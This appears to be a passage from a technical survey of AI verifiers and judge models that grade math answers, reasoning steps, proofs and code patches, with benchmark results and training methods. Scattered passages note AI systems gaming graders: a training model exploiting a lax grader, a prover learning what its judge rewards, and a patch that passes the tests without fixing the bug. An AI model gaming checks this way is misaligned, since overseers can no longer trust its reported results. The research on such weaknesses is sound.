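CompassVerifier's third verdict, "invalid", covers responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. Liu and colleagues wanted a separate label for these because a model in training might exploit a grader that handles them badly. More than half of their training examples are real responses, and the rest are synthetic examples that either recreate common grading mistakes or restate formulas in equivalent forms. Adding the synthetic examples raised the 7B model's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5% on their own test set, VerifierBench.

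On that test the 32B model reached an F1 of 87.7%, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) and 42.1% for Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba, September 2024). The 32B model scored lowest in mathematics, at 80.8%. The comparison puts Qwen2.5 at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed the cases on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, so at least one of those models got each remaining case wrong. All the general models also had to answer without reasoning.

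### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two unrelated groups each released a test of answer matching called *VerifyBench*. Xu and colleagues tested FARE on the one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues. Its standard set has 1,000 questions, divided equally among four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and short text. Each question has one right and one wrong response, and at least two people labelled every response.

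To build the hard set, the researchers had five strong models grade about 1.45 million responses and looked for responses on which they split three to two. People labelled a sample of these, and 1,000 went into the benchmark. Most of those 1,000 were wrong answers.

| Checker | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 93.2% | 72.6% |
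| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 95.9% | 87.9% |

Math-Verify beat GPT-4o on the hard set, but probably only because its rules readily reject answers and most answers in that set are wrong. On the standard set, it judged 85.6% of numeric answers correctly but only 51.6% of short text answers, where guessing would score 50%.

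The choice of cases also explains Qwen3-32B's low score on the hard set, since it was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the set. On every case, at least two of the five were wrong, so their average score could not be much above 60%. The hard set is therefore of little use for comparing those five with other models. The specialised matchers had no clear advantage over the best general model on either set, although xVerify-8B is far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

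Answers with several parts caused many of the errors. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1% of those with multiple values. Models often rejected correct sets of values because the order differed from the reference. GPT-4o judged 78.1% of equations correctly. Models tended to reject unsimplified equations because they looked different from the reference, without checking whether the two were equivalent.

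Yan and colleagues also removed the references. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the standard set fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other models lost 5 to 19 points. This fits the finding in *No Free Labels* that judges rely heavily on a reference when they cannot solve the problem.

The other *VerifyBench*, which Li, Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests matchers across subjects and input formats. It has 3,989 university-level or competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B (Alibaba, March 2025) wrote one response to each, averaging about 4,600 tokens, and people marked 45% of the responses as correct. The matchers were given either the extracted answer or the whole response, with an output limit of either 8 or about 4,000 tokens.

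The xVerify models did well overall, and the best was right 91.0% of the time with whole responses and short verdicts. But in mathematics the four models accepted only 54% to 65% of right answers, whereas xVerify-3B had accepted at least 92% on every mathematics dataset in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The AAAI study chose questions whose answers can take many forms, which may explain the gap.

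More lenient matchers made the opposite mistake. When allowed to reason, General-Verifier accepted 88% of the right mathematics answers, but its overall accuracy in mathematics was only 69%, so it must have accepted many wrong ones too. The general model Qwen3-14B (April 2025) scored 91.1% across all four subjects under the same conditions, about the same as the best xVerify model.

The format of the task also affected the results. Xuzhao Li and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering returned no valid verdict within 8 tokens. The best xVerify model gained about two points from seeing the whole response instead of the extracted answer. Liu and colleagues saw larger effects when they changed the grading instructions on Yan and colleagues' hard set. Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) fell from 78.5% to about 63%, and xVerify could not follow the unfamiliar instructions. CompassVerifier-32B,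 which was trained on many versions of its prompt, lost only three points.

### What a match cannot show

Every checker in this section would accept a pupil's answer that 16/64 equals 1/4, even if the pupil got it by cancelling the sixes, which is an invalid method. The prompts for CompassVerifier and FARE both instruct the judge to ignore mistakes in the reasoning.

CompassVerifier's prompt forbids the judge to question the reference, so a wrong reference leads to wrong grades. The "invalid" verdict offers little protection, because Liu and colleagues told their annotators to use it when a reference was visibly cut off or had the wrong number of parts, and a wrong reference can be complete and plausible.

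Developers have to find bad references before the judge uses them. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each question eight times and dropped the question if none of its answers matched the reference. This removes many wrong references, but also some correct ones whose questions were too hard for Gemini.

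## How are judges trained to find errors in steps and proofs?

Comparing final answers cannot catch flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, which is common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts read model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found errors in 3.5% of these solutions for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH) and 51.8% for olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH). Training a judge to catch these errors requires data that marks where each solution goes wrong.

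### Where step labels come from

Some judges are trained on labels from people. PRM800K, a public dataset from 2023, contains about 712,000 human labels for individual steps in model-written solutions. Few groups can afford that much human work, so many ask a strong language model to check each step instead. Others need only the problem's final answer. They sample continuations from each step and base its label on the share that reach that answer.

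A "hard" label calls the step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. A "soft" label is the success rate itself.

Both kinds of label can mislead. In the solution of x² = 5x that divides by x and loses the root x = 0, if a model continuing from the division recovers the lost root 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight continuations gives both roots. The hard label then marks the division as correct. On difficult problems, if the model can finish from a sound step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the step is marked as an error.

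Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared all three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Alibaba, September 2024) on labels from each source and tested them on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first faulty step.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
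|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A language model (Qwen2.5-72B) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so only the labels differ. Continuations gave the best labels for grade-school problems and the worst for olympiad problems. On another olympiad-level part of the test, the model trained on continuations accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, as one would expect if its training labels had marked sound steps as errors. By contrast, the model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older set of continuation labels, accepted 93.8% of the correct solutions in that part but located only 7.4% of the errors.

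Continuation labels therefore depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that models that reflect on their work inflate the success rate of bad steps by going back and repairing them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that labels are less accurate for early steps than for later ones, and that sampling so many continuations takes a lot of computation.

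One remedy is to combine two imperfect sources. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and the language model placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the solutions, and training on them worked about as well as training on the full set with the language model's labels. The filter also discards hard cases in which one of the two sources was right. Human labels still have an advantage on this task. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically inferred step labels did very poorly on ProcessBench, and the strongest model in the comparison had much more step-level supervision.

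### ProcessBench and its score

Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024. It has 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families, to problems from four existing test sets. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution, using a reference solution. Three annotators marked each one, and up to two more joined until three agreed on a step. The researchers dropped solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total.

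Even among the solutions kept in the benchmark, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed olympiad-level solutions in Omni-MATH, compared with 95.9% of the error-free grade-school ones. The discarded solutions were probably among the hardest to judge, so the benchmark may overstate how well a judge would do on all of a model's solutions.

The score is a balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. A flawed solution counts only if the judge identifies the first wrong step. On Omni-MATH, the process reward model trained on PRM800K accepted 86.1% of the sound solutions as correct and found the first error in 29.8% of the flawed ones, for a score of 44.3.

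The final score averages the four parts. In the original tests, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) scored 61.9 and o1-mini (OpenAI, September 2024) scored 87.9, while the best process reward model released by others scored 42.1. General models that could reason before answering scored well above small models trained to score steps. FARE-20B and GPT-5 later scored about 84, slightly below o1-mini, so the benchmark no longer separates strong judges well.

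### Step judges that write out their checks

Three groups trained small judges in 2025 that reason about each step before giving a verdict on it.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a judge with very little data. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba, November 2024) to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, and kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 labels, and fine-tuned reasoning models on them. The resulting judge, ThinkPRM, scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than a classifier trained on all 712,000 labels. The small dataset somewhat understates the training involved, because the models had already learned to reason at length. They mostly needed to learn to stay on task, since before fine-tuning they often looped, ran out of space or solved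 the problem themselves instead of checking the solution.

Matching every step is a much stricter filter than matching the final verdict. A judge that guesses gets the final verdict right half the time, but it gets eight steps in a row right only 0.4% of the time. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered by the final verdict alone, they collected 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, yet the judge trained on the larger set was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions. Another weakness they noticed in judges that write one long check is that calling a step wrong makes the judge more likely to reject the steps that follow.

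Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, had their judge write both an analysis of each step and a Python script to test it, then decide after seeing the script's output. They also changed the way continuations become labels. A step counts as correct if

success rate after the step / success rate before it ≥ 0.8

A step that cuts the success rate from 60% to 10% has a ratio of 0.17, so it fails, whereas a hard label would pass it because some continuations still succeed. The rule can also fail valid steps, such as a sound but awkward substitution that lowers the rate from 60% to 40%, a ratio of 0.67. Zhao and colleagues therefore dropped every solution in which these labels differed from a language model's judgment on any step, which removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples.

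The 7B judge scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, while a version trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately scored 60.0. The labelling rule mattered less, as hard labels gave 73.2 and requiring that the success rate not fall at all gave 72.3. With a majority vote over eight checks, the full judge scored 80.5, but a judge trained only to write the analysis, without Python, still scored 78.8.

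Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the judge in *StepWiser*. Splitting a solution at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that explains it, so they first taught the solving model to divide its own work into complete units. This reduced the average from about 10 steps per solution to between 6 and 7, which left fewer continuations to sample for labelling. Even so, labelling with the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. The judge then received one step at a time, with the problem and the earlier steps, and earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label.

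The best 7B version scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for the best classifier trained on the same kinds of labels. Xiong and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, using the same labelling rule throughout.

| Training | 1.5B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary fine-tuning | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, critique then verdict | 36.2 | 60.5 |

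Written reasoning added only 2 points at the smaller size but more than 12 at the larger, perhaps because the larger model reasons well enough to benefit from it. At 1.5B, rejection-sampling fine-tuning on critiques scored 23.1, no better than the classifier. When 56.5% of the training labels were "correct" instead of 50%, the 7B judge drifted towards approving everything and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

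These results do not settle whether reinforcement learning is the better way to train step judges. GenPRM, trained with fine-tuning alone, scored higher than StepWiser, but it started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used stricter filtering.

### Hard2Verify and errors by stronger models

The solutions in ProcessBench come from models that were modest even in 2024. For *Hard2Verify* (October 2025), Pandit and colleagues collected solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator marked each solution, and three rounds of review followed. Only 58% of the steps were correct. The share of fully correct solutions was much lower, because an error invalidates every step that depends on it. Only 4 of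 Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

The benchmark's three tasks are marking every step, deciding whether the whole solution is flawless, and naming the first faulty step. For the second task, the researchers fail a solution if the judge rejects any step. The table gives balanced F1.

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
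| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (January 2025) | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Scores for whole solutions are higher partly because a judge can get credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if its reason is wrong. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions but correctly identified the step with the first error in only 62.7% of them.

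Some judges that had done well on ProcessBench did badly here. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 on the same task. It approved almost everything, passing 97.6% of the sound solutions but finding the first error in only 1.3% of the flawed ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The percentages for the process reward models are consistent with a set of about 100 solutions or fewer, not all 200, so comparisons with them are approximate.

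In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation between polynomials held for a single value, then claimed that it held in general. The annotators failed the step, but the judge, Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance, 2025), passed it without mentioning the leap.

Longer reasoning helped much more than repeated judging. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, August 2025) from low to high improved its score for marking every step from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort judgments didn't meaningfully improve results. The wording of the task also mattered. When the researchers asked the judge to mark every step and took the first rejected step as its answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

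### Scoring whole proofs

The first faulty step is an awkward target for judges of long proofs, because the first error may be harmless. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge to list a proof's faults and then score the whole proof. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had one of DeepSeek's own models write and revise the proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

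The judge then learned by GRPO. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the judge's, the reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. A judge that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

This reward does not depend on the reasons for the score. The earlier proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 factors it as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and shows that one factor is even, but never mentions divisibility by 3. An expert would probably score it 0. A judge that also gives 0 earns the full reward even if it objects to the factorization, which is correct.

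The researchers' remedy is meta-verification. A second judge, the meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the first judge's analysis. It gives the analysis 1, 0.5 or 0 according to whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians scored a set of analyses in this way to provide its training data. The first judge's reward then becomes

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

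The next table works this out for four invented analyses of the n³ − n proof.

| Analysis | Score given | Reward from score alone | Meta-verification score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds that divisibility by 3 is missing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Objects to the correct factorization | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the gap but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Approves the proof | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

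With the old reward, GRPO gives the first two analyses the same advantage, +0.90, so it trains the judge to invent errors as readily as to find them. The new reward changes the advantage to +1.68 for the analysis that finds the gap and −0.76 for the one that invents an error. This works only if the meta-verifier rejects the false objection; otherwise, the invented error still gets full reward.

After this training, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The final judge learned from both sets of expert scores, so it can do both jobs.

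### Labelling new proofs without people

Shao and colleagues used the judge to train a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the judge needed new labelled examples to keep up. At first, mathematicians labelled these examples with help from the judge's analyses. The researchers then automated the labelling in three stages.

1. The judge writes n separate analyses of a proof.
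2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In all other cases the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 16 and k is 2. Three analyses score a proof 0, four score it 0.5 and the rest score it 1. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three zeros, the proof gets a label of 0, even though most analyses scored it 1. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no automatic label.

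The method assumes that a judge is more likely to find a real flaw if it makes more attempts, and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. A judge that notices a particular flaw 20% of the time has a 97% chance of noticing it at least once in 16 independent attempts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

The weak point is the label of 1, which marks a proof as perfect. If the judge always misses a certain kind of flaw, it approves a proof with that flaw in every analysis, and the proof enters the training set labeled as perfect. The judge then learns to approve that flaw with more confidence. The meta-verifier can catch errors the judge invents, but nothing in the procedure checks a unanimous approval.

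### Expert reasons and repaired proofs

Kong and colleagues involved experts more directly in training the judge that grades proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026). They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a 2026 model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and about 2,000 expert annotations, each giving a verdict on a proof and explaining its faults. To save the experts' time, they first had a model judge every proof repeatedly, then sent the experts the proofs on which its verdicts differed.

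Their meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, has an easier task than DeepSeek's because it compares the judge's analysis with an expert's and does not have to determine whether a reported fault exists. It agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. However, every comparison requires a written expert analysis, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier can work on proofs that no person has read.

Proofs on which a judge gives conflicting verdicts are mostly invalid, and a judge trained on them learns to reject too many proofs. To supply more valid proofs, Kong and colleagues had the original models repair flawed ones using the experts' suggested corrections. They kept the repairs that passed checks by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 (both 2026), which added about 1,200 valid examples. The table shows the judge's results on 94 held-out proofs as they added each part, counting only whether the verdict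 is right.

| Stage | True acceptance | True rejection | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the reasons as well | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Acceptance only if all eight passes agree | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

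Rewarding the judge's reasons improved its verdicts slightly, though a difference of a few points on 94 proofs could be chance. The repaired proofs had a much larger effect, since without them the judge rejected more than 40% of valid proofs. With the right training and eight attempts, the 35B judge beat GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model that scored 70.6 on the same proofs at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers wrote the training proofs for the benchmark's own problems, so the test covers new proofs but not necessarily new problems.

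### Requiring every pass to agree

The last row of the table uses a unanimity rule, under which the judge reads the proof eight times and fails it if any reading ends in rejection. If the readings are independent and each has a 60% chance of missing a certain flaw, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The judge would then catch the flaw about 98% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reading.

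Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof also makes the judge reject more valid proofs. If each pass independently accepts a valid proof 95% of the time, all eight accept it with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the share of valid proofs wrongly rejected rises from 5% to 34%.

Kong and colleagues' figures are very different from these. A single pass accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23% of invalid ones. If the passes were independent and every valid proof had the same chance of acceptance each time, all eight passes would accept only 19% of valid proofs, but they accepted 79.4%. Eight independent passes would also accept almost no invalid proofs, but the actual figure was 15%.

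The passes come from the same model reading the same text, so they tend to repeat each other's mistakes. A rough calculation reproduces the second result. Suppose the judge can never detect the flaw in 15% of the invalid proofs and misses each of the other flaws 10% of the time. One pass then accepts 15% + 0.1 × 85%, or 23.5%, of the invalid proofs. Eight passes accept about 15%, because they catch nearly all the flaws the judge can detect and none of the others. Correlation removes most of the rule's benefit and most of its drawback. More passes of the same judge would hardly help, but a different judge that misses different flaws might.

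Shao and colleagues applied an even stricter form of the rule when their model searched for proofs of contest problems. The search on each problem could stop early only when a proof passed all 64 checks. If the checks were independent and each accepted a valid proof 95% of the time, the proof would pass all 64 less than 4% of the time. But the proofs for the contest problems that the model fully solved did pass all 64, so the judge must accept some proofs almost every time.

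### Which claims experts checked

A judge that labels its own training data, or grades the model trained to satisfy it, can seem to improve when it only agrees with itself more. Step judges mostly avoid this problem in testing because people marked the errors in ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify*. Their training labels may come from models, but the final answers used to check the continuations are known in advance. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains step judges without any ground truth, but it also reports its results on ProcessBench.

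Proofs written in ordinary language often have no such outside check. The table sorts the main claims about DeepSeekMath-V2 by who did the grading.

| Claim | Graded by |
|---|---|
| Analysis quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96 | Its own meta-verifier |
| Automatic labels agree well with expert judgment | Described only as "quality checks", with no figures |
| It wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | Its own judge, by a majority of 8 analyses |
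| Its proofs of 31 olympiad shortlist problems improved as it revised them | Its own judge, by a majority of 32 analyses |
| It solved 5 of 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition | Mathematicians |
| It did well on the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench | DeepSeek's experts, following the benchmark's guidelines |

The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 is the weakest evidence in the table, because the judge was trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that then measured the improvement. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini has a similar bias. DeepSeek's model was trained on proofs graded by this line of judges and those models were not, so it could have learned what the judge scores highly as well as how to prove things. DeepSeek's model and the judge may also make the same mistakes, because both derive from the same model.

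The contest results are much stronger evidence, since mathematicians read the proofs. They show that the whole system can produce correct proofs of very hard problems. They are less informative about the judge, because the mathematicians assessed only the highest-scoring proof of each problem, after a long search. A judge could pick good proofs out of a large pool and still accept many bad ones in ordinary use.

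Kong and colleagues tested their judge directly against expert labels, but on only 94 proofs. Their training data is also partly circular, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped certify the repaired proofs. The judge may therefore have learned to accept flaws that both models miss, and it then graded proofs by the same two models for the benchmark. All the proof-writing scores that Kong and colleagues compare with judging ability come from this pipeline.

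The judge's error rate on those proofs is probably lower than in the test, where it accepted 15% of flawed proofs, because the test used proofs that judges found hard. On doctoral-level problems, gpt-oss-120b scored only 2.2, which would be very unlikely if the judge accepted 15% of that model's flawed proofs. The judge is more likely to accept flawed proofs from the strongest provers, because their mistakes are harder to see.

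## Can a judge assess code without running it?

The usual way to grade a program is to run it on inputs with known outputs. A judge can instead read the code and decide whether it would work, and some developers combine the two methods.

### The case for each method

Running code gives direct evidence of how it behaves. For example, a single run on a list of negative numbers reveals the fault in the earlier function for finding the largest number in a list, but a judge that only reads the code could easily miss it.

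Short exercises are easy to run, but models now often change large existing projects. A repository is a project's files and their history, an issue is a bug report or feature request, and a patch is a proposed change to the files. To test a patch, a developer has to install the exact software the project depends on, usually in a sealed environment called a container, then find the relevant tests and write a script to run them. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Dockerless* that automated tools can do this for only a limited share of repositories, and that many private and older projects have no usable tests.

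In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined small, clearly described changes to Python projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub and found that only 28% came with tests. Building a container for one issue takes about seven minutes of human work even with a language model's help, and the hundreds of containers that run at once during training tend to crash under load.

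A judge that reads the code can also make finer distinctions than tests can. A test suite returns only a pass or a fail, so a nearly correct patch gets the same result as a hopeless one. A judge can score the nearly correct patch higher, and it can penalize problems that tests rarely cover, such as needless changes to other files.

### Errors in test suites

Tests sometimes accept faulty code and sometimes reject correct code. If every test of the largest-number function uses a list with a positive number in it, the faulty version passes. A test that is too narrow can fail a patch that solves the problem, for example by requiring an error message with exact wording that isn't in the issue.

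SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real issues, had this second fault even though people had screened it. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, add that tests taken from real projects are sometimes unrelated to the issue they accompany.

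These errors affect most of the results below, because researchers usually use test outcomes both to train code judges and to score them. A judge that accepts a correct patch is marked wrong if the tests reject it.

A patch can also pass good tests and still be poor work. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving certain figures caused a crash because one part of the program did not pass on an object that another part needed. A model's patch returned an empty box whenever the object was missing, which passed every test but left the cause of the bug in place. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) sets a higher standard, which is whether a project's maintainer would accept the change into the project.

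### CodeJudgeBench

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how well judges can assess code by reading it, when tests have already determined whether it is correct. It contains 5,352 pairs of responses for three tasks, built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming contest problems from May 2023 to April 2025.

- **Generation (2,103 pairs).** Strong models wrote several solutions to each problem. The researchers ran the tests and paired a solution that passed them all with one that failed.
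- **Repair (2,409 pairs).** Models received a failing program and its error message and tried to fix it. Each pair has one successful fix and one unsuccessful one.
- **Test writing (840 pairs).** Models received a problem and an input and had to predict the correct output. Each pair has one right prediction and one wrong one, for different inputs.

The judge picks the better response without running any code. Jiang and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows 7 of the 26 judges.

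| Judge | Generation | Repair | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B (March 2025) | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| RM-R1-32B (May 2025) | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B (2024) | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |

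Models that reason at length before answering did best, and one of them, the small Qwen3-8B, beat a 70B judge that does not reason this way. Training a model as a judge did not help by itself. RM-R1-32B, a judge trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored lower than the original model on all three tasks. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judge training sets contain too little code and too many general preferences.

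Some judges' accuracy changed by as much as 14% depending on whether the right response came first or second. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second response on every task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. When 12 judges saw only the programs, they averaged 79.5% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges respond to coding style as well as correctness. Another possible reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics. The two models' pairs also come from different problems, because each model's set included only problems that it had solved in some attempts and failed in others.

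Judges did badly when they scored each program separately. When they used a scale of 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7%, and tied the rest. On such a coarse scale, a program with one subtle fault can easily get the same score as a correct one.

### Small judges trained on code

A little specialised training can make a general judge better at assessing code. Xu and colleagues at Salesforce made FARE-Code by giving their general judge, FARE-20B, one more round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on 15,000 pairs of programs from the AceCoder dataset. They tested it on CodeJudgeBench using consistent accuracy, a metric on which guessing scores 25%. On the test-writing task, FARE-20B scored 11.7 points higher than gpt-oss-20B, the model it was trained from, and FARE-Code scored another 10.5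 points higher.

The paper's headline figure, a 65% improvement by FARE-Code over gpt-oss-20B on this task, is relative. The total gain of about 22 points is 65% of roughly 34, so accuracy must have risen from about 34% to about 56%. FARE-Code therefore still chose wrongly, or changed its choice when the two answers were swapped, in more than four pairs out of ten. About half of the gain came from FARE's general training, before it was trained on the AceCoder data.

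A code judge's training data also becomes outdated as problems get harder and the models that write the solutions improve. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by weighting old examples unequally. The main training set for its small judge (1.7 billion parameters) uses LiveCodeBench problems from before August 2024, with solutions by fairly weak models. A smaller "meta set" uses problems from the following six months, with solutions by stronger models such as o4-mini (OpenAI, April 2025). Unit tests determine the labels in both sets.

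Training alternates between two steps. The judge learns from the weighted old examples, and then the weights change according to how that learning affected its loss on the meta set. For example i, the change in weight is proportional to

ψᵢ × aᵢ

Here ψᵢ measures how much the judge can still learn from the example. The alignment aᵢ is positive if learning from the example reduces the loss on the meta set, and negative if it increases the loss. Under GRPO, ψ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the judge picks a passing solution. ψ is 0.5 when p is 50%, about 0.22 when p is 95%, and zero when the judge is always right. Harder examples that resemble the newer problems therefore gain the most weight.

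The researchers tested JURIST on 131 later problems, each with four solutions by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale (December 2025). JURIST picked a passing solution for 84.7% of them, compared with 83.2% for the 16B version of DeepSeek-GRM and 76.0% for a random choice. On the hard problems, it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) at 73.8%. Judging the whole set cost $0.23 with JURIST and $106.48 with Claude.

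However, few of these problems tested the judges. All four solutions passed for 63.4% of them, and none passed for another 13%. On the remaining 31 or so, where the choice of solution mattered, JURIST chose correctly about 28 times and DeepSeek-GRM about 26. On the hard problems, a perfect judge would have scored 75.4%. JURIST and Claude were both about one problem short of that, so the test could not have shown JURIST to be better than Claude, or Claude to be much better than JURIST.

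No single comparison gives strong evidence for the weighting itself, either. On hard problems, weighting beat adding the meta set to the training data by 3.9 points, which is two or three problems. But it did at least as well as unweighted training under all four training methods that Qin and colleagues tried, so it probably helps.

### Judging a patch to a repository

A patch may be only a few lines long, and whether it works often depends on code outside it. Four recent judges make up for this in different ways.

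| Judge | What it reads | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| R4P (October 2025) | The issue and four competing patches | Test results for 14,628 patches |
| SWE-RM (December 2025) | The issue and the full record of the agent's work | Test results for agents' attempts |
| Agentic Rubrics (January 2026) | The issue, one patch and a checklist based on the repository | None in the main version |
| Dockerless (June 2026) | The issue, one patch, a reference patch and evidence from the repository | Test results for patches to 3,700 issues |

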